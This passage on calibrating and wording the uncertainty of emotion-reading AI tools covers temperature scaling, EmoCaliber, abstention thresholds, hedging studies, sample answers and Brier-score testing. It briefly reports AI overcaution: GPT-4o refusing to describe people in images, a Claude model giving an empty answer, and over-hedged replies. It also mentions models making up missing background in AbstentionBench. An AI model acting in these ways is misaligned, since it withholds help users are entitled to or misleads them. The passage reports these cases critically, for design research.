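A developer can adjust a model's probabilities without changing the model itself, using examples that people have labeled. Inoshita and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

*Temperature scaling* adjusts the confidence of every answer by the same rule. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, the earlier answer of 5, 90 and 5 percent becomes 16, 68 and 16 percent, and its divergence from the five listeners falls from .22 to .07. The developer chooses the T that works best across the whole set of examples. This needs little data because the developer chooses only one number, but it never changes the order of the emotions, so if the model gave "angry" a higher probability than "sad", it still will after scaling.

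*Bias correction* subtracts each emotion's average error from its score. GPT-5.4-mini chose "disapproval" 18 percentage points too often, so the correction takes 18 points off every "disapproval" score, whether the comment is furious or merely curt, and rescales the rest.

*Isotonic regression* learns a separate conversion for each emotion. If observers choose "annoyed" only 35 percent of the time when the model gives it 80 percent, the method converts 80 to 35. Its only restriction is that raising the model's score can never lower the corrected score, so it is more flexible than the other two methods but also more likely to fit noise in a small sample.

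| Average divergence from human labels | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | .558 | .587 | .584 | .453 |
| Temperature scaling | .546 | .562 | .572 | .449 |
| Bias correction | .505 | .559 | .518 | .487 |
| Isotonic regression | .491 | .518 | .500 | .471 |

Isotonic regression reduced the divergence by 12 to 14 percent for three models but increased it for Qwen. No corrected model came close to RoBERTa's .30. These methods use only the model's scores, not the message itself, so they apply the same correction to any two messages with the same scores, even if one is clear and people disagree about the other.

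A correction can also look much more successful than it is. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their classifier, its expected calibration error fell from .14 to .03, but its average distance from the 100 people's votes on each item fell only from .26 to .22. The scaling removed some of the worst mismatches but also worsened some answers that had matched the votes almost exactly.

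The same methods would work for felt emotion if the known labels came from the people described. A developer could collect a few thousand messages whose writers had reported their feelings, then use isotonic regression to convert a model's score of 80 percent for "annoyed" into the share of writers with that score who reported being annoyed. None of these studies did this. Collecting the reports would be the difficult part, since the fitting takes seconds.

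### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a confidence level is to ask for one in the prompt. *EmoCaliber*, discussed below, tests this on images that people had labelled with emotions. Choosing among many emotions, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images, picked the right label 41 percent of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 49 percentage points. GPT-5 was right 43 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 28 points.

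With open models, a developer can instead read the probability the model assigned to its answer while generating it. For Qwen3-VL, these probabilities had a calibration error of less than half a percentage point when the task was only to tell positive images from negative ones. But like a tool that always gives the base rate, they barely distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher probability only 51 percent of the time, where chance is 50.

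A model's answers can also depend heavily on how the developer words the prompt. Zhang and colleagues gave speech models the same recordings with five different prompts, some of which also asked for a transcript or a description of the voice. For Qwen2-Audio, the gap between the best and worst prompt exceeded 20 points of macro F1 in 11 of the 35 collections. When a model's reply was garbled, the researchers assigned every emotion an equal probability. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a product it would make a software error look like an ambiguous voice.

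### Asking many times

Another method is to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. Forty responses to one message cost a few cents at the prices Inoshita and colleagues paid. The delay from repeated asking may be a bigger problem for glasses used in a live conversation than for a chatbot.

But a model can repeat the same mistake 40 times. In *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026), five samples from GPT-5.4-mini disagreed on only 12.5 percent of lines of everyday dialogue. Five human raters disagreed on 72.6 percent of lines in another collection, taken from *Friends* and private chats. The difference in material may explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. Five samples from one model are more like repeated answers from one person than answers from five people.

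Developers can increase the variety of a model's answers by raising its *temperature*, a setting that makes its choice of words more random and is unrelated to temperature scaling. In Inoshita and colleagues' experiment, raising it from 0 to 1 lowered GPT-5.4-mini's divergence only from .575 to .554, and the correlation between the model's entropy and people's didn't improve. Pooling answers to differently worded prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did, also adds variety, but it captures the model's sensitivity to wording, which may not match what divides human listeners.

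### Training a model to state its confidence

Training takes the most resources and has produced the best results. *EmoCaliber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL in three stages on about 143,000 labelled images. In the first stage, the model learned to describe the people, objects and setting in an image before choosing an emotion. In the second, it learned to add a confidence level. The target was above 50 percent for right answers and below 50 percent for wrong ones. Wrong answers closer to the right emotion had higher targets, so mistaking amusement for contentment had a higher target than mistaking it for anger.

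The third stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours those with higher rewards. The researchers rewarded right answers, and also added log(c) to the reward when an answer with confidence c was right and log(1 − c) when it was wrong. This added term is highest on average when the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the model is right 60 percent of the time on a certain kind of image. If it states 60 percent, the term averages −0.67. If it states 90 percent, it loses less when it is right but far more when it is wrong, and the average drops to −0.98.

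The finished model had a calibration error of 13.6 points when choosing among many emotions, about half the 26.3 of the next best model. It was right 55 percent of the time. Most of the improvement in calibration had appeared by the end of the second stage, when the error was 14.7. On kinds of images it hadn't trained on, including abstract art, its error was 12.2, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.

EmoCaliber was only slightly better than GPT-5 at showing which answers to trust. It gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one 71 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for GPT-5. Training mostly lowered the model's confidence overall, which a simple correction might have done for much less money. The reinforcement learning was also fragile. In the first attempts, the model reported more than 90 percent confidence for most answers but got only about half of them right. Changing the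 reward and removing a step that rescaled the rewards fixed this only when done together.

An EmoCaliber confidence of 80 percent means an 80 percent chance that its answer matches the one label stored with an image. It doesn't mean that 80 percent of observers would agree, let alone that somebody in the picture feels that way, and many of the images contain no people.

### Learning from disagreement

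Other researchers train models on the observers' disagreement. *AmbER²* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the full vote shares as the target, so if two of five listeners heard anger, the system was trained to give anger 40 percent. One part of the system works from the voice, one from the words, and a third combines them. During training, the combined part learns more from whichever of the other two is closer to the listeners' votes. This helps when voice and words conflict, as when someone says "Fine" in an angry tone. The divergence from listeners fell by about 11 percent on both acted speech (from .216 to .193) and podcasts (from .368 to .328). Even with this training, the system remained much further from listeners on natural speech than on acted speech.

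*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to write out a probability for each label and rewarded it for matching the human votes, with extra weight on the items that divided people most. It compared this with rewarding the majority answer. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, majority training raised accuracy from 60 to 70 percent but also increased the distance between the model's probabilities and the human votes from .375 to .477. Training on the votes reduced the distance to .181 and raised accuracy to 77 percent. (These distances are square roots of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so they aren't comparable with the figures above.) On podcasts, training on the votes reduced the distance much less, from .640 to .544, and majority training also reduced it, to .580.

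For a company that wants to report how observers would read a message, a small model trained on vote shares seems the best choice if the company can afford the labels. If it can't, sampling a chatbot and correcting the results is a reasonable substitute when messages are clear, but a poor one when they are ambiguous. None of these methods supports a confidence level for what the sender feels, because the training labels either came from observers or had nothing to do with anyone's feelings.

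### When the tool should decline to answer

If the developer doesn't set a confidence threshold for abstaining, the model's default applies. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions and could decline. Without instructions about how sure to be, it tended to decline when its confidence was below about 77 percent. That threshold might suit a quiz, but it wasn't set for judgments that could affect a manager's reputation.

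Franc and Paplham give the classical rule, which is to answer only if the expected loss from answering is no greater than the cost of abstaining. Let W be the cost of a wrong reading, S the cost of silence, and p the chance that the reading is right. The tool should answer if

(1 − p) × W ≤ S, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − S/W

If a wrong reading is five times as bad as silence, the tool needs to be at least 80 percent sure before offering one. If it is twice as bad, 50 percent is enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating such a threshold and its matching penalty in the model's instructions. If a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, a 50 percent threshold corresponds to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, and a 90 percent threshold to a nine-point penalty.

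An evaluation has to penalise refusals to answer, or a tool that never answered would rate as the safest. Fan, Zhang and Chen (2026) include such a penalty in *GCUL*, where they evaluate a classifier that can label a short text "uncertain". On one collection, accuracy rose from 89.4 to 95.0 percent when the classifier declined fewer than 9 percent of texts. Out of 1,000 texts, that is about 60 fewer errors and at most 90 refusals, which is worthwhile if an error is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a refusal. Neither this method nor its rivals worked on the Reddit collection that Inoshita and colleagues used. Abstention helps when a model's errors are concentrated in cases it can recognise, and errors about emotions in Reddit comments apparently aren't concentrated in this way.

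Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that wrongly telling the employee that the manager is annoyed does 10 units of harm, because the employee withdraws and the manager never learns why. Wrongly saying that the manager isn't annoyed does 5, because the employee may push too far. Saying nothing does 2, because the employee goes on worrying or has to ask. To minimize expected harm, the tool should say "annoyed" if the chance is at least 80 percent, "not annoyed" if it is at most 40 percent, and decline to answer in between. It should therefore decline to interpret the scowl after the scene with the client, which made anger 75 percent likely. In the ordinary meeting, the same scowl meant only a 25 percent chance of anger, so the tool should say that the manager probably isn't angry. A display that simply names the expression would wrongly report anger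 there.

It would be fairer to let users raise the tool's confidence threshold, but not lower it below a fixed minimum, than to give them full control. Users know best how much silence harms them, but much of the harm from a wrong reading falls on the person described, who has no access to the settings. The minimum should be higher when the user has power over that person. If a wrong reading could damage an employee's review, for example, it might be 50 times as harmful as silence. The threshold would then be 98 percent, which no tool discussed here could reach from a message that says only "OK."

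Declining also does less harm when the tool can offer something else. If it can't determine whether the manager is annoyed, it may still be able to predict how readers would take the message or suggest a question for the manager. In the employee's case, this might reduce the harm of silence from 2 to 1, which would raise the threshold for "annoyed" from 80 to 90 percent.

The rule needs a value of p for the specific claim the tool is making. If the developer has only observers' labels, the tool can apply the rule to "many people would read this as annoyed" but has no tested value of p for "your manager is annoyed". It should then never make the second claim, however high the model's stated confidence.

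## Wording the answer

A well-calibrated system can still mislead people through its wording. Suppose a developer's tests show that 70 percent of readers would take "Fine. Do it your way." as annoyed. An employee who receives that message and asks the AI about it sees only a sentence such as "This probably sounds annoyed", and will act on whatever they take "probably" to mean.

### What people understand by "probably"

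*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) lists the probabilities that people typically attach to words like "probably". The median is 95 percent for "almost certain", 70 for "probably" and "likely", and 20 for "unlikely". But interpretations of "probably" vary by about 13 points either way. If an assistant says a manager is "probably" upset, an employee who takes that to mean 83 percent may start avoiding the manager, while one who takes it to mean 57 percent may let it go.

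"Possible" is worse, because people use and understand it to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, according to research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 language models gave for 11 such expressions with surveys of people. For "possible", the models averaged about 51 percent and people about 37 percent. The human average is misleading, because people's answers cluster near zero and near 50 percent.

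If a model picks "possible" to describe an even chance, many readers will think it is much less likely. I think developers should write a short list of phrases and tie each one to a range of tested probabilities, rather than let the model choose its own words. They would need to test the list again in each language. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) cites a finding that German accountants assigned significantly lower values to the probability words in international accounting standards than American accountants did.

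Rephrasing a statement with the opposite term can also change the probability it conveys. By the medians above, "unlikely to be annoyed" means a 20 percent chance of annoyance, but "likely not to be annoyed" means a 30 percent chance. A tool should therefore use one phrasing consistently.

Numbers avoid some of these problems, but users may not know where a number comes from. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), where people checked a chatbot's answers to medical questions, one participant complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined." "About 7 in 10 people would read this as annoyed" is clearer than "70 percent confidence" because users know what the number counts.

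### What a hedge does to the reader

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty its users pick up. In the first experiment, people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with the models' usual explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities were higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78 percent of the time. The same was true of people's estimates only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

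In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a good reason to keep the AI's answer to the employee short, rather than writing three paragraphs about a five-word message.

The second experiment also varied whether explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose and fell with the certainty expressed. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the opening matched the model's internal probability, people judged the answers' accuracy better. They still didn't answer more of the exam questions correctly, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. Similarly, learning that the chatbot is unsure doesn't tell the employee what the manager feels, so the chatbot also needs to suggest what the employee can do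 about the uncertainty.

Another experiment did find that hedges improved people's answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people yes-or-no medical questions and an AI system that was right only half the time. When some of its answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it 75 percent of the time instead of 81, and got 73 percent of the questions right instead of 64. The improvement came from questions that the AI got wrong, where people's accuracy rose from 33 to 48 percent. That was still below the 65 percent that people with no AI scored on the same questions.

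"It's not clear, but…" had smaller effects than "I'm not sure", and they weren't statistically significant. People more often attributed "I'm not sure" to the AI's own limitations (21 percent, against 7 percent for "It's not clear"), and "It's not clear" to a hard question or conflicting information (52 percent against 41). A tool can therefore say "This message is ambiguous" when readers would interpret a message differently, and "I can't tell" when the software is bad at reading a particular face.

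A hedge also has to appear where the AI is likely to be wrong. In an experiment by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026), 210 people judged recordings in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place but couldn't see the piece it chose. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78 percent of its wrong moves. When the messages described the chosen piece and expressed doubt about the wrong moves, they accepted 36 percent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

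But the researchers knew which moves were wrong and hedged those. When they placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. Wording can't fix a confidence level that doesn't separate right readings from wrong ones.

We can learn little from most of these experiments about the people who use assistive tools. Steyvers, Kim and their colleagues recruited from general online panels, and autistic readers may react differently to "I'm not sure". *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports the closest test with disabled users, a study of 15 blind and low-vision people. Its images showed things like maps, rooms and medicine bottles, not people's feelings.

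### A pattern for the answer

A good answer names the cue, gives the most likely interpretation, adds one or two plausible alternatives, explains what would tell them apart, and suggests a way to ask the person described. None of the studies here tested all five parts together, and some parts have better support than others.

Naming the cue lets the user check the tool's reasoning. If the tool cites the message's shortness, the employee can reply that the manager always writes like that. The puzzle experiment supports naming the cue, since precise descriptions helped people catch mistakes, though hedges helped more. But those people knew which piece was wanted, whereas the employee doesn't know what the manager feels, so the cue may mainly show the employee how little evidence there is.

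The answer should include the most likely reading because that is what the user asked for. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated correct answers, wrong answers and, in most groups, refusals. They were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. A tool that withholds a reading it could support will probably lose users to one that guesses, though that does not justify guessing. The answer should claim only what the evidence supports, which for the manager's message is how people would read it.

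Chen and colleagues' study gives the best evidence for including alternatives. Participants tried to spot unreliable claims in AI descriptions of images. They flagged an average of 0.5 claims per image when given a single description and 2.6 when given a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed. Of these flags, 118 in total, 91 were for wrong or speculative claims and 13 were false alarms. However, some participants took agreement between models as a sign of truth, which is risky when interpreting emotions because models tend to share mistakes.

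An alternative is worth including if a fair share of readers would choose it and it would change what the user does. For example, "Your manager may have been in a hurry" is worth including, but "Your manager may be testing you" is not, because nothing in the message suggests it. Two alternatives are enough, since 13 of the 15 blind participants found the full list of nine descriptions too much to process.

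If the AI explains what would tell the readings apart, the employee can use what they already know about the manager. This advice is based on expert opinion. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring guide for chatbots' medical answers, gives two points out of five for a generic "please consult a doctor", three for naming the missing information, and five for answers that, among other things, suggest a sensible next step. It doesn't test whether patients make better decisions after reading such answers.

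Asking the person described is logical, because only they know what they feel. The question should still make sense if the tool's reading is wrong. For example, if the tool tells an employee that their manager seems angry, the employee could ask "Shall I go ahead?" and get the information they need, whatever the manager's mood. "Are you angry with me?" puts the manager on the spot and invites a polite denial.

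### The manager's message

Here are three answers to the employee's question, "Is my manager angry?"

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | "Yes. Your manager is annoyed that you challenged the plan and is being passive-aggressive. Keep your distance for a few days." |
| Over-hedged | "It's hard to know. This could potentially suggest frustration, acceptance, tiredness, indifference or something else. Tone can be difficult to interpret in writing, and everyone communicates differently." |
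| Good | "Taken literally, it's a yes. Many people would also find it a bit annoyed, because it's so short and came right after you disagreed. Your manager may just have been busy, and I can't tell which from this message. If they usually write like this, don't read much into it. You could reply, 'Thanks, I'll go ahead. Let me know if you'd like to talk it through first.'" |

In the overconfident version, the assistant infers a feeling, its cause, and the manager's character from five words. Its advice could also start an exchange of cold emails, which would seem to confirm the reading even if it was wrong.

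Everything in the over-hedged version is true, but it doesn't help the employee. It can also do harm, because it lists frustration first without indicating how likely each item is, and a worried reader may remember only "frustration".

A developer who hasn't tested how people read messages like this one should drop the sentence about what many people would find from the good version and keep the rest.

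### A friend's face

A blind user photographs a friend across a café table and asks how the friend looks.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | "Your friend is sad." |
| Over-hedged | "There is a person in the photo. I can't determine how people feel from images." |
| Good | "Your friend is looking down, and the corners of their mouth point down too. Many people would say they look sad. They may just be reading, because the photo stops at their shoulders and I can't see their hands. You could take another photo from further back, or ask how they're doing." |

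Real models have given answers much like the over-hedged version. When Chen and colleagues tested models on images of people, GPT-4o refused to describe them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered, "The person has well-defined eyebrows." Both models are old now, but the risk of such overcaution remains.

The cue comes first here because the user can't see the face. The employee can reread the manager's message, but a blind user who hears only "sad" has nothing to check it against. Confident wording makes this worse. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study trusted a description that had factual errors because it contained no "perhaps" and "sounded more factual".

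It also helps to mention what the photo cuts off. According to *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), blind users often can't tell a bad photo from a bad prediction, and tend to blame themselves when the AI fails. The same study found that they prefer to clear up ambiguity through conversation, so the tool should let this user ask a follow-up question, such as whether the friend has a menu in front of them.

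### A caption with room for one word

A deaf employee is reading captions on a video call when the manager says "Fine. Do it your way." in a flat voice. The captions have no room for alternative interpretations or advice.

| Version | Tag |
|---|---|
| Overconfident | "angry" |
| Over-hedged | "unclear" |
| Good | "flatly" |

An adverb is useful here because it describes how someone spoke, whereas an adjective such as "angry" describes the speaker. Google's emotion tags, which now also appear on YouTube according to Android Authority, include nouns such as "sadness", which leave open whether the sadness is in the voice or in the person. "Sadly" would do for a film, but "flatly" or "loudly" is safer for a real manager on a call.

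"Flatly" also gives the deaf employee information they can't see. In *CapTune* (2025), a study of captions for sounds other than speech, deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers called these captions critical to their emotional engagement. They disagreed about how much information they wanted, and some didn't want captions to repeat what was already visible. The employee can see the manager's scowl, so the caption should describe only the voice, and the employee should be able to choose how many tags appear.

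If the voice has no clear quality, the caption should have no tag. Repeated "unclear" tags would be tiring to read and would soon mean nothing. The settings page can explain once that tags describe the voice, and that a line without a tag isn't necessarily calm.

### When the user replies

Suppose the employee adds, "They write to everyone like that." The answer should change a lot: "Then you can read very little into how short it is. I'd take it as a yes." With the invented numbers from earlier, the chance of hostility would drop from 43 percent back to 20.

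If the employee instead adds, "They've resented me since the reorganisation", that is an opinion, so the tool should keep its answer conditional: "If they do resent you, annoyance is more likely, but this message doesn't show that they do."

Asking for context before answering can make people check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant first asked two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Those people felt better understood, but they spent less time reading the recommendations (55 seconds instead of 81) and accepted more of the ones that broke a stated requirement (52 percent instead of 39). They were especially likely to accept a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about.

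An employee who has just answered "Does your manager always write like this?" might accept the AI's interpretation too readily. I would have the AI give a provisional answer before asking the question. That order also suits users who find follow-up questions off-putting, as most of the autistic participants in Jang and colleagues' study did.

If a user insists on a yes or no, the tool can give one to any question the evidence settles: "Yes, many people would read this message as annoyed. I can't tell whether your manager is annoyed, because the message doesn't say how they feel." If the user asks again, the answer should be just as uncertain, since repeating the question adds no evidence. It is worth including the reason the tool can't tell. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, a short reason made people noticeably more satisfied with refusals when refusals were rare, though the improvement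 was too small to be statistically significant when they were frequent.

The employee may also ask whether the manager is punishing them, or is a passive-aggressive person. A good answer would be: "You can't tell from one message. It would look more like a pattern if your manager went cold whenever you disagreed, and not at other times. You could note what happens the next few times." The notes should include the friendly replies, because someone who records only the cold ones will find a pattern whether or not it exists.

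### "I just wanted an answer"

One objection to this pattern is that it gives the user too much to consider. The employee asked about a message with two possible meanings and received three readings, a test and a draft reply. Many autistic users want direct answers, and each extra reading gives someone prone to overthinking more to worry about.

I think this objection is a good reason to shorten the answer, but not to leave out the uncertainty. The tool should give one plain answer first and state its limit once: "It's a yes. It may sound annoyed, but I can't tell if your manager is." The alternatives and the draft reply can wait until the user asks for more. Of Chen and colleagues' 15 participants, 11 liked the short summary best, and most of them ranked the detailed version second.

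The limit has to stay in the first answer, though, because many people will never ask for more. It should also appear only once. Putting "might", "possibly" and "in some cases" in one sentence adds no honesty and leaves the reader to work out how many separate doubts there are. Heavy hedging can also drive people away. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study found the hedging AI "very non-committal" and didn't feel they could trust it.

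### Warning on weak evidence

Some messages justify speaking up even when the worrying reading is unlikely. Suppose a friend writes, "You won't have to worry about me much longer." They may be moving out, or they may be thinking of suicide. Let M be the harm of missing a real danger, F the harm of a false alarm, and p the chance that the danger is real. A warning does less expected harm than silence if

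p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

If missing the danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a 2 percent chance of danger is enough to justify a warning. But if every warning had only a 2 percent chance of being right, 49 out of 50 would be false alarms. So the rule works only when a false alarm does little harm, which depends on what the tool recommends. "Call your friend today and ask how they are" does almost no harm if the friend is only moving out. "Your friend is suicidal" is a claim about a feeling, with no more evidence than any other such claim, and it could lead the user to do something drastic.

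According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people take the same probability word to mean a higher likelihood when the consequences are more severe. "Possibly suicidal" may therefore suggest a higher likelihood than the developer intended. It is better to state the likelihood separately from the reason for acting: "This may well be about something else. I'm mentioning suicide because it would be serious, so please call them today."

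Suggesting that a user ask the other person how they feel can be dangerous. If a user describes a partner who has threatened them and asks whether the partner is still angry, the tool should instead point to a helpline, the police or someone the user trusts. The threats are reason enough to do this, whether or not the partner is still angry. A manager's curt reply is not a safety matter, and developers who treat every sign of displeasure as one will frighten users about people who were only busy.

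## Testing whether a system claims too much or too little

A few impressive examples won't show how often an assistive AI labels a calm manager angry, or how often it refuses to interpret a plainly furious one. A developer can write one good answer about a message like "Fine. Do it your way." by hand, but the finished product will answer questions about thousands of messages, faces and voices that nobody at the company has seen. Measuring these errors requires a planned test, and several of the most important decisions come before anyone runs the software.

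### Choose the standard of truth

Testing a tool that makes claims about both readers and the manager requires votes from the readers and self-reports from the manager, preferably for the same messages.

Self-reports can be unreliable. Some people can't easily name what they feel, and a manager may not admit to irritation in a study the employer is paying for. Timing matters too. In the speech collections El-Tawil and colleagues used, observers agreed much better with actors who rated themselves from a recording than with people who rated themselves straight after speaking. A developer should collect the reports privately and within minutes, let people choose several emotions or "not sure", and ask what they felt separately from what they meant to express.

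These labels may cost less than developers expect. Li and colleagues paid people $2.50 each to upload and label 5 to 15 of their own posts, so 729 posts from 123 people cost about $300 in participant payments. A cheaper method is to collect stories in which people have already named their emotion, hide the emotion word, and have a model fill it in. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) did this with 33,679 accounts of personal experiences. But these stories come only from people who know their feelings and are willing to share them, and a story contains far more information than a five-word reply.

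Observers are easier to recruit, but they can all make the same mistake. A panel of only non-autistic observers will record the majority's misreading of autistic people as the correct answer. The panel should therefore include autistic observers, and the developer should also report their votes separately. Observers also need a way to say that they can't tell, such as the "unrecognizable" option that Li and colleagues gave theirs.

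The most useful test cases are messages for which readers' labels conflict with the writer's own, as when most readers think the writer was annoyed but the writer reports feeling relieved. Developers need both kinds of label to find these cases.

### Build the cases

A test should cover the cues, settings and people that the product will encounter, such as blunt emails at work, flat voices on family calls, and the faces of autistic and non-autistic people from several countries. Some cases should pair the same message with different background information. For example, the tool should rate annoyance as a less likely explanation for a manager's blunt email when the user adds that the manager writes to everyone that way.

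In *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Chou (2024) objects that researchers testing speech software commonly remove the cases that observers disagree about, and proposes keeping every recording and every rating. Removing these cases can change a test substantially. In the collection of Reddit comments that Inoshita and colleagues used, all the labellers agreed on only 13.6 percent of comments. A test limited to those would leave out most of the messages that people need help with.

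Some test cases should have no answer, such as a photo too dark to show a face, or a question about the manager's character based on one message. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions from 20 collections, including questions that were impossible to answer, left out necessary information or depended on opinion. Training models to reason step by step made them, on average, 24 percent worse at declining to answer. According to *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025), which summarises that work, models often made up the missing background, and they were worst at declining when a question was subjective or left something out. "Is my manager angry?" is subjective and leaves out information, so these results are a good reason to include unanswerable cases, though newer models may do better.

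The test also needs easy cases. If a colleague writes "I'm really annoyed that you moved the meeting", a tool that replies "tone is hard to judge in writing" has failed.

### Score the confidence level

Suppose a developer has 100 cases in which the people described reported their feelings, and 40 of them were angry. For each case the system gives a probability of anger. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between that probability and what turned out to be true:

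Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the person was angry and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

A system that always estimates a 90 percent chance of anger is off by 0.1 for the 40 angry people and by 0.9 for the other 60, so it scores (40 × 0.01 + 60 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.49. One that always estimates 40 percent scores (40 × 0.36 + 60 × 0.16) / 100 = 0.24. The second system is perfectly calibrated, since 40 percent of the people were angry, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular manager is angry.

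Suppose a system gives 40 of the people a 70 percent chance of being angry, and 28 of them were. It gives the other 60 a 20 percent chance, and 12 of them were. The system is calibrated at both levels and scores (28 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.49 + 12 × 0.64 + 48 × 0.04) / 100 = 0.18.

| System | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 50 points | 0.49 |
| Always says 40% | 0 | 0.24 |
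| Says 70% or 20% | 0 | 0.18 |

Calibration error alone would rank the last two systems equal. The Brier score separates them because it can be split into parts:

Brier = base-rate term + calibration penalty − separation

The base-rate term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for all three systems. The system that always gives 90 percent incurs an added penalty of 0.5² = 0.25 for being 50 points too confident. The last system's score falls by 0.06 because it separates a group in which 70 percent were angry from a group in which 20 percent were. A developer should therefore compare any score with 0.24, the score anyone could get by always giving the base rate and ignoring the message.

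A *reliability diagram* shows where a system is over- or underconfident. The horizontal axis is the stated probability and the vertical axis is how often the emotion was present, so a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The system that always gives 90 percent has a single point far below the line, at 90 across and 40 up. Each point needs many cases. With 28 angry people out of 40, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 82 percent, and narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 320 cases at that stated probability alone.

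Real systems can end up like the system that always gives 40 percent. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) tested several ways of correcting the confidence of eight language models that rated texts for qualities such as emotion and politeness. The corrections often cut calibration error from above 40 points to below 3, but many did so by moving nearly every confidence level close to the base rate. A company could truthfully advertise the smaller error while selling a tool whose confidence levels no longer distinguished good readings from bad ones.

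Finally, a test should measure how the tool's accuracy changes when it declines to answer. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which it names a reading. If the 70-or-20-percent system calls the first group angry and the second group not angry, it has full coverage and is right 76 times out of 100. If it names a reading only when it is at least 80 percent sure, it answers only the 60 "not angry" cases and gets 48 right, for 80 percent accuracy at 60 percent coverage. Plotting accuracy at every possible threshold shows how much each extra refusal improves it. Refusals don't improve the accuracy of the system that always says 40 percent, because it is equally sure about everyone.

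Declining to answer when confidence is low can even make results worse. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to judge whether sentences in Federal Reserve minutes favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, then estimated how those judgments related to inflation. The estimate was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's. Keeping only sentences on which the model was more than 90 percent confident lowered the estimate to 0.026, further from the human-label estimate.

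A developer can also measure accuracy and coverage on one scale by adding up harm. The invented values from earlier were 10 units for wrongly calling someone annoyed, 5 for wrongly saying they aren't, and 2 for silence. If the same values apply to anger, always saying "angry" causes 600 units of harm over the 100 cases, and never answering causes 200. The 70-or-20-percent system does least harm if it declines to answer for the first group and says "not angry" for the second. That causes 80 units from silence and 60 from wrong answers, or 140 in total.

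### When observers disagree

These scores assume that each case has one right answer. That is reasonable when the person described has said whether they were angry, although mixed feelings may require a separate score for each emotion. When observers disagree, Baan and colleagues object to ordinary calibration measures because they treat the majority's choice as correct, which makes a system look underconfident if its probabilities match the share of observers who chose each answer.

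The Brier score has the same problem. If 70 of 100 readers find the manager's message annoyed and the developer records only the majority's answer, a system that gives annoyance a 70 percent probability scores 0.3² = 0.09, while one that gives it 100 percent gets a perfect 0. A developer who chose the system with the better score would move the product towards claims like "Anyone would see that this is annoyed", even though 30 of the readers didn't see it that way.

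Scoring the system against each reader's vote fixes this. An answer of 70 percent then scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and an answer of 100 percent scores 0.30. No system can score 0 here, because the readers disagree. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the system's probabilities directly with the vote shares for each item, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is another way to do that. To find out what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item at random and measured how far those shares were from the shares in the full 100. A developer can do the same with spare votes, and shouldn't expect software to get closer than a second panel of people would.

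### Count overreach in the answers

A system can have excellent probabilities and still write "Your manager is punishing you", so the developer has to test the text too. The method is to go through each answer, mark every statement about the person described with its level of claim, and decide whether the evidence supports it. Here is the overconfident answer about the manager, coded this way:

| Words in the answer | Level of claim | Supported by the message? |
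|---|---|---|
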